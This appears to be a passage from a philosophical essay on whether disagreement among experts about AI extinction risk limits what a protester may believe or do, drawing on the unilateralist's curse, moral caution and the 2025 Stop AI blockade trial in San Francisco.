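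Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* proposes an attitude closer to how an argument strikes the person who has worked through it. A philosopher's *inclination*, much like an independent impression, is her judgement when she sets aside the evidence from other people's agreement and disagreement. Barnett's later paper *Six Roles for Inclination* (2024) compares it to the judgement of jurors who have seen a video but must disregard it when reaching a verdict, so their verdict may differ from what they think happened.

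The protester's 90% estimate may be an inclination of this kind, and if she reports it, others learn how one more person judged the arguments. But Barnett's proposal does not imply that she should disrupt someone else's working day because of it.

### Why a community needs dissenters

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists can make more progress as a community if some of them pursue theories that look less promising. To illustrate, suppose a missing aircraft has an 80% chance of being in the north and a 20% chance of being in the south. Ten crews are available, and each has an independent 50% chance of spotting the wreck if it searches the right area. If all ten go north, the chance of finding it is about 80%. If four of them go south instead, the chance rises to 97.5%, and those four can still agree that the aircraft is probably in the north.

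Elgin and Kirk Lougheed use the benefits of diversity to defend people who keep their beliefs when peers disagree. Barnett thinks these benefits are real but that people can have them while still deferring, because their inclinations can vary even when their beliefs converge. The example of the crews in the south supports Barnett. They need instructions to search there, and believing that the aircraft is there might make them more enthusiastic but would not otherwise help.

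Barnett gives a similar example with five people on a logic team, who vote on the answer to each problem. Vi is right 90% of the time and the others 75% of the time, independently of one another. The team is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for her own answer, but only 90% of the time if everyone copies Vi. With these numbers, one member can copy Vi without making the team less accurate, but if two or more do, Vi's answer always wins and the team's accuracy falls to 90%. The value of one member's independent vote therefore depends on how many others vote independently.

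The team example also shows that a member's reasons to think independently don't extend to acting alone. Each member votes for her own answer, and the team submits the majority's choice. A member who loses the vote and hands in her own answer anyway doesn't make the team more accurate. A protester who publishes her argument is like a member casting a vote, while one who blockades a laboratory is trying to act on her answer before the others have accepted it.

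Tebben (2013), in *Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Coherent Error Attribution*, argues that even in research, people should not always rely on their own judgment. Suppose Alice and most of her colleagues accept a theory that Beth rejects. If every disagreement required a change of mind, Beth alone could push Alice off a promising project. But researchers who could ignore all disagreement would be free to spend years, and other people's money, on ideas that almost nobody thinks will work. Tebben concludes that a researcher should usually hold firm against one peer and give way to many. When a whole audience objects to a speaker, it is more likely that the speaker is too tired to think clearly than that everyone else is.

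Under Tebben's advice, the protester could keep her 90% estimate after arguing with one sceptical researcher, which the conciliatory view does not allow. She could not keep it after reading the surveys, unless the respondents had largely copied one another. The advice is also meant for mature fields, where experts share their evidence and agree on how to use it. The study of extinction from AI isn't such a field, so it has more room for minority projects but offers less reason to trust any of them.

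None of these arguments was meant to justify imposing burdens on people outside the inquiry. When a research project fails, the losses fall mostly on the researchers and on the institutions that chose to fund it. Marshall tested his theory in 1984 by drinking a culture of the bacteria, and developed an inflamed stomach. Secretly giving it to a colleague would have been a different matter, however useful the result. Callender's fast is closer to what Marshall did, and a blockade is closer to dosing a colleague, though it usually does much less harm.

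A campaigner might answer that movements need a division of labour too, with some groups lobbying while others try blockades, because nobody knows which tactics work. This is a fair reason for variety among tactics that burden only the people who choose them. It is a weaker reason for blockades, because a failed blockade wastes outsiders' time and may damage the rest of the movement. Letting each group choose its own tactics also leaves the decision to blockade with whichever group is most optimistic about blockades, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

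### Moral judgements and forecasts

Some philosophers doubt that people should defer about moral questions at all. Alison Hills (2009) imagines Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking about it, she asks a trustworthy friend and believes her friend's answer that it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out what follows for leather shoes. Hills thinks acting well involves doing the right thing for the right reasons, and Eleanor doesn't have those reasons.

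Sarah McGrath has asked why deference like Eleanor's seems odd when relying on an accountant about tax does not. But her work gives a confident protester little support, because she has also argued that people don't have moral knowledge about questions on which equally good judges disagree with them.

A decision to blockade combines moral judgements with forecasts. Whether a company may gamble with everyone's lives and whether a protester may burden bystanders to stop it are moral questions. The protester also has to forecast the chance of extinction and the chance that a blockade will help. Hills's argument gives her a reason to work out the moral questions for herself, and AI researchers have no special authority on them. But the argument gives her no reason to keep an extinction estimate of 90%, because making a forecast without consulting experts doesn't make anyone a better person.

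This division may help her, because she can accept the researcher's 5% and still judge that no company has the right to take a 5% risk of killing everyone without asking them. She can publish that argument and march for it without claiming to know more about AI than the experts do.

A protester who blockades an AI company must make a further moral judgement, about whether she may obstruct its employees. She should make that judgement for herself too, but the employees may also make it for themselves, and one who thinks she has no right to stop him isn't obliged to defer to her. Similarly, someone who decides after careful thought that eating meat is wrong can give it up and urge others to do the same, but she needs another argument to show that she may padlock a butcher's shop.

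A protester might claim that she can simply see the forecast is true. Fleisher argues this way about factory farming, saying that people can recognise that farm animals are conscious and suffering, and can explain much of the disagreement by habit and the pleasure of eating meat. The protester could likewise explain away the experts' low estimates by pointing to the money in AI. But nobody can observe a future extinction as they can observe a suffering animal, and the academics in Field's survey were nearly as sceptical as those in industry.

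### Telling the public that extinction is likely

Philosophers disagree about whether someone may publish a claim she doesn't believe. Plakias defends the practice and argues that penalising it would disadvantage conscientious and conciliatory philosophers, because they take disagreement seriously enough to give up their beliefs. Plakias names two opponents: Buckwalter, who thinks authors should believe what they publish, and Habgood-Coote, who reaches a similar conclusion by treating publication as a form of assertion.

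Fleisher distinguishes between reporting evidence and advocating a theory. A scientist who reports an experimental result expects her audience to believe it on her word, but when she declares at a conference that her theory is correct, she expects people to argue with her. Fleisher takes sincerity to mean not intending to deceive, and her declaration deceives nobody, because everyone at the conference knows that speakers there advocate theories they may not believe.

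People walking past a demonstration don't know this. If a protester whose own estimate is 13.5% tells them that extinction is likely, they will wrongly take that as her honest estimate. Endorsement doesn't help her, because she endorses the claim that AI will cause extinction, while saying how likely that is, given everything she knows, is a report about the evidence. She might follow Everett and say that it is likely "in my opinion", but most listeners won't realise that she would bet against extinction.

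An essay written for specialists may also end up quoted on a leaflet without its author noticing, and there its bold thesis reads like a prediction. Fleisher accepts that such confusion happens and recommends helping the public understand how researchers argue among themselves. Until the public does, an author who expects the public to read her essay can state her credence in its thesis.

Slogans are harder to judge. Many people discount a banner that reads "AI Will Kill Us All" as they do advertising. A blockade makes the same words more convincing, because people rarely risk arrest for a claim they consider improbable. A protester who holds that banner at a blockade may therefore suggest far more confidence than she has, even if she never states a probability.

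She doesn't have to exaggerate to be heard. At 13.5% she can truthfully say that AI might kill everyone, which is the wording Callender wants on Anthropic's products, or that she puts the chance at about one in seven. She can also give both her numbers and say which one she would bet on.

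## Arguments that disagreement binds action more than belief

Disagreement might restrict what a person can justifiably do even when it doesn't require her to change her beliefs. The protester could then be entitled to think extinction 90% likely and to argue for that in public, but not to join the blockade. The best-known argument for this view concerns groups of people who all mean well.

### When any one person can act alone

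In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, which then had almost none in the wild. He wanted something to hunt and thought a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Plenty of other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint didn't prevent the damage once Austin went ahead.

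Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the rabbits to illustrate the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of many people can do something that affects everybody, and each decides by her own opinion of whether it would be for the best, people will do it too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased. If some people overrate the act and others underrate it, their errors largely cancel out in the average, but whether the act happens depends on the single most favourable opinion. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

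Suppose 20 people are each considering an act that would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it good, and anyone who judges it good will do it. The chance that all 20 get it right is about 36%, so the chance that somebody does it is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If each person in a group independently judges correctly 95% of the time whether an act is harmful, and any one of them can carry it out alone, a harmful act would happen 23% of the time with five people, nearly two times in three with 20, and over 99% of the time with 100.

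People are less likely to mistake a disastrous act for a worthwhile one than to make the same mistake about a mildly harmful act. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate of an act's value is its true value plus a random error. If the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile. With four such people, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will think so.

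The errors also have to be independent. If all 20 people took their opinion from one leader, the chance of the harmful act would fall back to 5%. Members of a protest group who talk every week do not judge independently, so the number of groups and individuals who decide separately matters most.

### "Comply in action, defy in thought"

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who act out of concern for the common good. When any one of them could act alone, each should reduce her likelihood of doing so to the point where the group should expect neither too many such acts nor too few if everyone follows the policy. The principle also covers people who could spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify.

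One way to comply is to share evidence and arguments before anybody acts. If people's beliefs then converge, the problem disappears. Often they don't converge, as the Persuasion Tournament showed, and sometimes the people involved don't know of one another.

A person can also correct for the curse without consulting the others. Her decision affects whether the act happens only if all the others decline, so she should ask what she would think of the act if she knew that they had. Suppose any one of four people could stage a blockade. Before anyone assesses it, the blockade is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person independently judges correctly 70% of the time, and three of them act on their own judgement. If the fourth judges the blockade good, she should be 70% confident that it is. But if the other three have all judged it bad, the odds that it is good drop to 9 to 49, or about 16%,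 so she should stay at home.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do such calculations in real life. The correction also changes the protester's belief about the blockade, but her extinction estimate can stay at 90%. The other three may share that estimate and have declined because they think blockades backfire.

The remaining approach, *moral deference*, changes none of her beliefs. She still thinks the blockade is a good idea but lets the group decide whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the decision to the tallest of the 20 people, would cut the chance of the harmful act from 64% to 5%. If they voted, at least 11 would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about one in two billion if their errors are independent. Where nobody can organise a vote, each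 person can adopt the rule of acting only if she thinks a majority would approve. People can also defer to existing laws and customs, provided that this would lift the curse if everyone did it.

People who disagree can also set up a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines. A scientist who thought the danger was small could join the pause without changing her mind.

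Under moral deference, the duty to defer is therefore stronger for action than for belief. It also requires more than acting on a lowered credence. Even if the protester has given every expert's opinion its due weight and her credence still meets the threshold for the blockade, she would have to wait for the others.

There is good reason to want her to keep disagreeing with the group in her own thinking, because a group, like the logic team, usually votes more accurately when its members think for themselves. A commenter on the post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this point and concludes, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

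### Whose vote counts?

The protester can't follow this advice until she knows who belongs to the group. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to people able to do the act, who are at least fairly easy to identify. But they recognize that if two of the three people able to do something approve of it, and nearly all of the millions it would affect object, a majority of the three doesn't seem to settle the matter. The rule could also exclude people who are unable to do the act only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means.

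Both problems affect blockades. If only people who are ready to be arrested vote, the voters have mostly made up their minds already. The result may well change if PauseAI's members, who have promised to obey the law, vote too. It almost certainly will if the office workers also vote, at least where they outnumber the protesters. But if the blockade affects the risk of extinction, everyone alive has a stake in it, and nobody knows how they would vote.

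Bostrom and colleagues also describe five nations that could each carry out the same project to cool the climate. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let it influence the others when it won't accept the same limits. A protester could similarly argue that an AI company gives her no vote on whether to build its next system, so it has a weak claim to a vote on her blockade. This is a fair point against the company's managers, but not against a visitor whom the blockade keeps out of the building.

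### Dissenters who turned out to be right

The arithmetic of the curse also implies that requiring a majority can prevent good acts. Suppose a good act is so unfamiliar that each of 20 people has only a 5% chance of recognising that it is good. It gets done 64% of the time if any of them may act alone, but practically never if they need a majority.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history that unilateral action often does good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors wash their hands before delivering babies; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983. The post adds that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of lost promotions or prison, and that a general principle of conformity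 would only add to it. It recommends that people who want to stop an act point instead to the specific harm it would do.

Bostrom and colleagues largely accept the history. They write that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone had always followed their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably opposed leaking it, so he would have lost a vote among them, though he might have won one that included the public. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas are franker in an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), where they admit that under the principle, Galileo seemingly should have stopped promoting his astronomy, and call this embarrassing for their argument.

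The 2013 paper offers several explanations. People may remember lone dissenters who succeeded and forget those who did damage. Humanity may have been lucky, as a reckless gambler sometimes is. Or people may have been so deferential for other reasons that the curse brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. If deference is still that strong, removing the curse alone could make things worse, which the paper compares to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other.

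The protester should conform if past dissenters were lucky, but if they were offsetting too much obedience, she has to ask whether people today are too reluctant to blockade AI companies. Most people are reluctant, since they risk arrest and ridicule. But a member of Stop AI also faces pressure to take part, because her friends may admire her for going and be disappointed if she doesn't. She can learn little from the history about which pressure is stronger.

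### Does a blockade fit the model?

In the model, one person's decision is enough to bring about the outcome, as when Austin introduced rabbits to Australia by releasing his own. Nobody can stop AI development by blocking an office lobby, and a government considering a ban will still have to debate, draft and vote on it. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons for AI campaigners from protests against genetically modified crops, concludes that campaigns aimed directly at AI firms are unlikely to stop development. So if the act in question is halting AI, the protester isn't in a unilateralist situation.

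But any small group can carry out a blockade, and doing so may affect the reputation of everyone else who worries about AI. One participant in the forum discussion *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action (including civil disobedience) to pause AI development?* applies the unilateralist's curse to this case. He imagines that many people in the AI safety community consider blockading OpenAI's offices and most decide against it. They fear that its engineers will turn hostile to safety work, that the issue will become polarised, or that the whole field will look crazy. A small minority disagrees and blockades the offices anyway. He recommends that people in this position first consult a larger group and listen to the objections.

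His worry is reasonable because outsiders don't distinguish between the groups. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post about PauseAI, argues that whatever PauseAI does reflects on PauseAI US, and vice versa, whether or not they are separate organisations. Stop AI has a different name, but newspaper readers may still see all three as the people who protest against AI. *Go Mobilize* also notes that small AI protests have had far more media coverage than their size would suggest, so a few protesters can affect how the public sees all the others.

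If blockades affect support for the protesters' demands as little as the climate studies suggest, the curse does little harm, however often people give in to it. The forum participant thought that another blockade of a fossil fuel company would do less damage, because there had already been so many that one more wouldn't set the tone for the movement. Protests against AI were rare when he wrote. By the same reasoning, after several years of them, one more blockade outside Anthropic is less dangerous to the cause than the first one was.

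A blockade also differs from the model in needing more than one person. In the model, it doesn't matter who acts or how many join in, but a protester who stays at home may leave a blockade too small to work. Her decision can matter even when others have decided to go, so other people's refusal is a less useful guide than in the example with four people.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the argument but thinks that society already deals with many of these situations. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite a warning of possible side effects, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. An entrepreneur can pursue an idea that most people consider worthless, because it will fail in the market if they are right. A blockade is subject to similar checks. The police clear the doorway within hours, a court decides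 whether the protesters broke the law, and the public and its representatives decide whether to heed their demands. These checks limit most of the damage that a mistaken blockade could do, unless somebody gets hurt.

### Does building advanced AI fit it better?

Armstrong names three areas in which such safeguards are missing: rare but extreme disasters, activities that governments regulate too little, and new technologies. He says future AI belongs to all three. He also singles out large technology companies, because they can release an innovation to huge numbers of people before anyone can regulate it.

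If one developer builds a system that kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, and the other developers' caution will have been useless. Suppose five developers are each considering whether to build a system that is in fact too dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. The chance that at least one builds it is 41%. A joint pause that needs all five also has a 41% chance of failing if each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing to take part.

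Developers also have commercial motives, whereas the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A commenter beneath *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that without this assumption it no longer follows that the act happens too often. That is true in general, but a developer that hopes to profit from building will go ahead on a lower estimate of the benefit to everyone else, which makes the problem worse. Scientists also face little pressure against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that scientists are now rewarded for being original and for getting there first, so they may no longer be too deferential.

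The developers' best reply is that it matters who builds the system, whereas in the model the act has the same value whoever does it. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals will say that if it stops, somebody worse will take its place. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced a similar choice in 1939. He had realised that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out and he feared a German bomb, he told colleagues, and Britain's bomb project followed. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Each developer is also relying on an estimate of what the others will do, and those estimates can be wrong in the same direction, though Rotblat's case doesn't show that they are.

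The advice to defer to existing institutions restricts protesters more than AI developers. Laws usually forbid blocking a doorway, but few stop a company from training a more capable model. But Bostrom and colleagues recommend deference only to institutions that would lift the curse, and a law that lets every developer decide for itself doesn't do that. National laws can't fully solve the problem either, since the most optimistic country may permit what the others forbid. A protester may also have reason to respect the law because democratic decisions have authority, but that reason doesn't depend on the curse.

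So the curse gives developers a stronger reason for restraint than it gives protesters. But protesters still have some reason for restraint, because a blockade can harm their movement whatever the companies do.

### Moral caution

The philosopher Jonathan Matheson reaches a similar conclusion about restraint without supposing that anyone else could do the same act. Matheson (2021), in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, defends a principle of *moral caution*. Once a person has considered the moral status of an act in her situation, she morally should not do it if both of these conditions hold:

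1. Given her evidence, she should either believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or suspend judgement about whether it is.
2. She knows that refraining from the act is not morally wrong.

Disagreement can then constrain her action more than her belief. It may only leave her undecided about the act, but being undecided is enough to make the act wrong. Feeling sure would not make it permissible, because the condition concerns what she ought to think.

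In Matheson's main example, Vlad is crushing cars with a compactor at a junkyard. His friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car. Marco, another friend, hasn't seen the girl but is quite sure that she isn't in it. Vlad should suspend judgement about whether the child is in the car, and so about whether crushing it would be a serious wrong. He knows that waiting isn't wrong. He must therefore not crush the car until he has checked, even if it is in fact empty. Someone with a second remote control for the compactor who already knew that the car was empty would be permitted to crush it.

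Suppose that Lola has raised many false alarms, and the chance of the child being inside is only 5%. Vlad should probably believe the car is empty, but nobody would think he may go ahead without looking. The principle gives this answer only if we treat exposing a child to a 5% chance of death, for no good reason, as a serious wrong in itself. That seems right, and it means that someone can act wrongly even if they correctly think disaster is unlikely.

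Under the principle, Matheson thinks a person may adopt a clear majority view among the relevant experts, but should suspend judgement if the experts are in "disarray", with no dominant view. He applies this to eating meat. Moral experts are divided about whether eating meat is seriously wrong, but nearly everyone agrees that not eating it is fine, so in most situations people shouldn't eat it.

### Applying moral caution to a blockade

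The principle forbids a blockade only if the protester should at least suspend judgement about whether it is a *serious* wrong. Making office workers wait for an hour is hardly a serious wrong, even if the protest has no good justification, but chaining shut a door that people may need in a fire could be one. The principle therefore restrains the more dangerous versions of the tactic and may not apply to a short sit-in.

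Most protesters would deny that they meet the other condition, which is knowing of an option that is clearly permissible. If everyone might die and a blockade might help prevent it, staying at home could be the serious wrong. Matheson accepts that his principle does not apply when a person knows of no such option.

But she can refrain from a blockade and still join a march or write to her representative. To deny the second condition, she has to think that doing those things instead might be wrong, which is much harder to defend. The evidence doesn't show that blockades work better than marches, and many people who share her fear of extinction never blockade anything. As with eating meat, people mostly dispute whether blockading is permissible, and few would say it is required.

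She could answer that knowledge is a high standard. With so much at stake, perhaps even a small chance that the blockade would make the difference means she can't *know* that skipping it is all right. But then she couldn't know that it was all right to skip handing out leaflets or any other long shot, and the principle would never apply to anything connected with extinction. It wouldn't apply to the companies either, and presumably she wants it to.

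An objection to moral caution may help the protester more. It concerns a man who wants to marry a person of another race in a society whose moral experts disagree about whether that is seriously wrong. He knows that staying single is permissible, so the principle forbids the marriage. Matheson suggests either accepting this result as a misfortune of living among confused experts or weakening the principle so that it applies only when refraining requires no significant moral sacrifice from the person. The protester could say that doing nothing while a company endangered her children would be such a sacrifice. But if she can still campaign in other ways, giving up one tactic is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a marriage.

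The principle also doesn't apply to someone with a justified explanation of why the experts are wrong. A protester might argue that the money in AI biases the experts, but Field's survey gave that explanation little support. In any case, AI researchers have no special expertise on whether blockades are wrong.

### Do the developers know that they may proceed?

The protester sees the developer as being in Vlad's position, with his finger on the button while some experts shout that there is a child in the car and others are quite sure there isn't.

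Expert opinion on extinction looks divided, with estimates from near zero to near certainty, but a developer could object that a median of 5% is closer to a consensus that it won't happen. The version of the case with the false alarms shows why this doesn't settle the matter. The developer needs to know whether he may impose a risk of perhaps 5% on everybody, most of whom never agreed to it, and a low estimate doesn't answer that moral question. If informed people are divided on the moral question, he should suspend judgement on it too. He then no longer knows that proceeding is permissible, unless he has strong evidence that the real risk is tiny.

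Losing that knowledge isn't enough to oblige him to stop. Under Matheson's principle he must also know that stopping isn't wrong, and developers argue that it is, much as protesters argue that continuing is wrong. Developers say that a halt would delay cures for diseases or leave the technology to less careful people. These are serious claims about what the world should do, but they are less convincing about what one company must do, because hardly anyone thinks that a firm would do wrong by dropping its most dangerous project and working on something safer. The case is clearer still for an individual engineer, because nobody has a duty to work on self-improving AI. If she should suspend judgement about whether the work is a serious wrong, then as a matter of moral caution she should leave it.

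The protester can't use moral caution to argue for a ban. Matheson points out that although moral caution implies that individuals shouldn't eat meat, it doesn't support a law against eating it, because people dispute whether such a law would be permissible. Banning meat and allowing it are then both controversial, so neither is the cautious option. A permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence is at least as controversial. Moral caution can therefore support Callender's request that Anthropic stop its work on recursive self-improvement, but it supports neither side on the ban, which is Stop AI's main demand.

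Some philosophers reject moral caution altogether. Brian Weatherson thinks people should care about what makes acts right or wrong, such as a child's life, and that avoiding acts merely because they might be wrong is a kind of fetish. Matheson replies that if taking large moral risks is itself wrong, then a person who avoids such risks is responding to what makes an act wrong. Weatherson's objection also has little force here because he aims it at purely moral uncertainty, while developers and protesters are also uncertain about what will happen.

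### In praise of doing nothing

*In Praise of Passivity* (Huemer 2012) compares today's voters, activists and political leaders to medieval doctors, whose remedies mostly did nothing or made patients worse. When George Washington had a severe throat infection in 1799, his doctors drained a large part of his blood in a single day, and he died that night. They meant well and were following standard practice.

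He argues that political knowledge is very hard to acquire and that individuals have little incentive to acquire it. Even experts understand society poorly and are bad at predicting its future, so only the simplest and least controversial political claims are reliable. Someone who intervenes without a precise understanding will probably do more harm than good, and should very often stop trying to solve social problems.

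If disagreement binds action more than belief, the protester may believe what she likes about extinction but should do almost nothing about it. This conclusion fits the evidence on blockades uncomfortably well, because even researchers who study protest disagree about whether its effects help a movement. A protester who expects a particular blockade to help is therefore claiming to know more than they do.

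One obvious objection to passivity is that it protects existing arrangements. Econlib (2014) answers that trying to solve society's problems is itself the existing arrangement, so giving it up would be a big change. That answer works for government programmes that people could repeal, but less well for a growing danger, which may do harm even if people do nothing, just as an untreated infection may kill a patient.

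It is also unclear why ignorance should make an intervention harmful on balance. If the protester has no idea what a blockade will do, it could as easily help as hurt, and the only effect she can count on is its immediate harm. Huemer also needs to claim that society is like a complicated machine that mostly works, so random adjustments usually damage it. This is plausible for a stable society, but less so for one that AI companies are already changing quickly, because there may be no working arrangement left to preserve.

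Activists might be especially poor judges if commitment to a cause makes them ignore evidence against it. *Ivory Towers and Concrete Flowers* (2025) contrasts a similar worry about political philosophers, that political affiliation keeps them from being objective, with the reply that they risk bias whether or not they are politically active. Wanting to please friends can bias a protester, but it can also bias an engineer who has never been to a protest. Both should check their reasoning with someone who disagrees, and the engineer can't assume that staying out of politics has made her neutral.

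Defenders of activism can also point to the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes. The campaigners couldn't predict all the consequences, and waiting until they understood society precisely would have been a terrible mistake. Huemer could reply that these campaigns rested on simple moral claims, although many people disputed those claims at the time. The protester's case also rests partly on a simple claim, that no company may gamble with everyone's lives. The rest consists of forecasts about AI and the effects of protest, the kind of claim Huemer distrusts most.

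But his argument also counts against building AI that nobody fully understands. He addresses it to political actors, but an extinction caused by AI would also kill people who refused to use it, so a defender could not exempt the companies by saying that they only sell products customers can refuse. Companies that expect AI to transform society are intervening in society on a larger scale than any activist, and they understand at best part of what will follow.

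Whether Huemer's reasoning supports the protesters therefore depends on what they ask for. A company that stops training more capable models is doing less, much as he recommends. A worldwide ban would require governments to do much more, such as tracking computer chips and punishing violators for decades, and they would understand the side effects no better than they understand AI.

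## Breaking the law while others dispute the danger

In June 2026 a San Francisco jury had to judge a real blockade, unlike the invented one discussed so far. The people behind it thought human extinction might be only a few years away.

### The chained doors at OpenAI

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED. Guido Reichstadter said the group had a "right of necessity" to stop a threat to their lives. He then chained the handles of the front door together, locked the chain and sat down in front of the door with several others. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years.

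The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account of what followed. OpenAI called 911 to have the protesters removed. Police told them they were on private property but could carry on a few feet away on the public pavement. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

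Kaufmyn didn't deny what she had done. At a press conference in November 2025, she said the defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", but she gave no probability. KQED reports that Stop AI's members often cite a 20% estimate from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which is four times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

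Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. Stop AI had announced the same defence for an earlier trial over its 2024 blockades, arguing that OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". To support the defence, Kaufmyn's side subpoenaed Sam Altman as a witness, and a member of her defence team served him while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed the subpoena that December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, but when the trial opened she still hoped to issue another.

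The jury heard about the danger from an expert witness, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about uncontrolled AI (Gazetteer SF, *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). It is less clear whether the judge let the jurors acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, says they were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which implies that they considered the question. But the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, didn't mention necessity when she announced the verdict, and neither did Gazetteer SF when it reported the sentence.

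The verdict doesn't necessarily mean that the jurors rejected Kaufmyn's opinion of the danger. If the judge withheld the defence, it shows little more than that she did what she had admitted doing. If he allowed it, the jurors may have believed everything Russell told them about AI but convicted her because they didn't think a locked door would help.

Jurors found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail. On 22 June the judge sentenced her to 14 days, of which she would serve seven because each day in jail counted as two. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but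 Gazetteer SF reported no appeal against the conviction.

Kaufmyn entered jail on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). That can only be true of people serving a sentence, since Reichstadter had been in the county jail the previous December for allegedly breaking a court order. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn spoke from jail and gave several reasons for the protest besides extinction, including surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Those reasons may win her public support, but a necessity defence has to identify an emergency that the crime was meant to prevent.

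### What a necessity defence requires

Someone who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard has a good necessity defence. Under California's standard jury instruction, CALCRIM No. 3403, the defendant has to show that all six of these conditions are more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
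3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed this too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The judge need not put the defence to the jury at all unless there is substantial evidence for each condition.

Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence that she was sincere, as the fourth condition requires. She also centred her public case on sincerity, telling reporters, "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," and asking what they would do. But under the fifth condition, a jury must also decide whether a reasonable person would have shared her belief, so a defendant who is honestly convinced of something absurd fails that condition however frightened she was.

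A reasonable person doesn't have to agree with the expert median. Russell's testimony and the 66 or more researchers who answered 70% or higher in 2023 could help show that informed people share Kaufmyn's fear. The harder problem for her is that the condition concerns whether the act was necessary. Someone could reasonably put the chance of extinction at 90% and still doubt that chaining the door of a closed office would help prevent it.

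A low estimate would not always defeat the defence either. If there is a 5% chance a child is inside a burning house, a passer-by can reasonably break down the door, because nobody else is there to help and getting in may save the child. The protester at OpenAI had other ways to oppose the company, and getting the door locked was unlikely to save anyone. Her defence would therefore probably have failed even if every juror had accepted her extinction estimate.

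Kaufmyn might answer that marches and letters had achieved nothing and so were not adequate alternatives. American courts have seldom accepted this argument from protesters. *United States v. Schoon* (1991) involved people who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson to oppose American policy in El Salvador. A federal appeals court ruled that the necessity defense never covers *indirect* civil disobedience, in which people break a law they don't object to in order to protest something else. The judges reasoned that such an act is unlikely to end the harm and that people can always petition Congress. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but Kaufmyn's protest was indirect in this sense, since she didn't object to trespass law.

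California's courts have also refused to let a defendant's beliefs determine what counts as a harm. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), an appeal court denied the necessity defence to demonstrators at an abortion clinic, who presumably believed just as sincerely that they were saving lives. The women they obstructed had a constitutional right to an abortion. A company's freedom to develop AI doesn't clearly have the same protection, so the parallel is inexact.

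### Rawls on clear injustice

A court may convict someone who was morally right to break the law, so a conviction doesn't settle whether the act was wrong. The best-known philosophical account of when civil disobedience is justified comes from John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls was writing about a nearly just democracy, where citizens normally have a duty to obey even some unjust laws. He saw open, nonviolent disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice.

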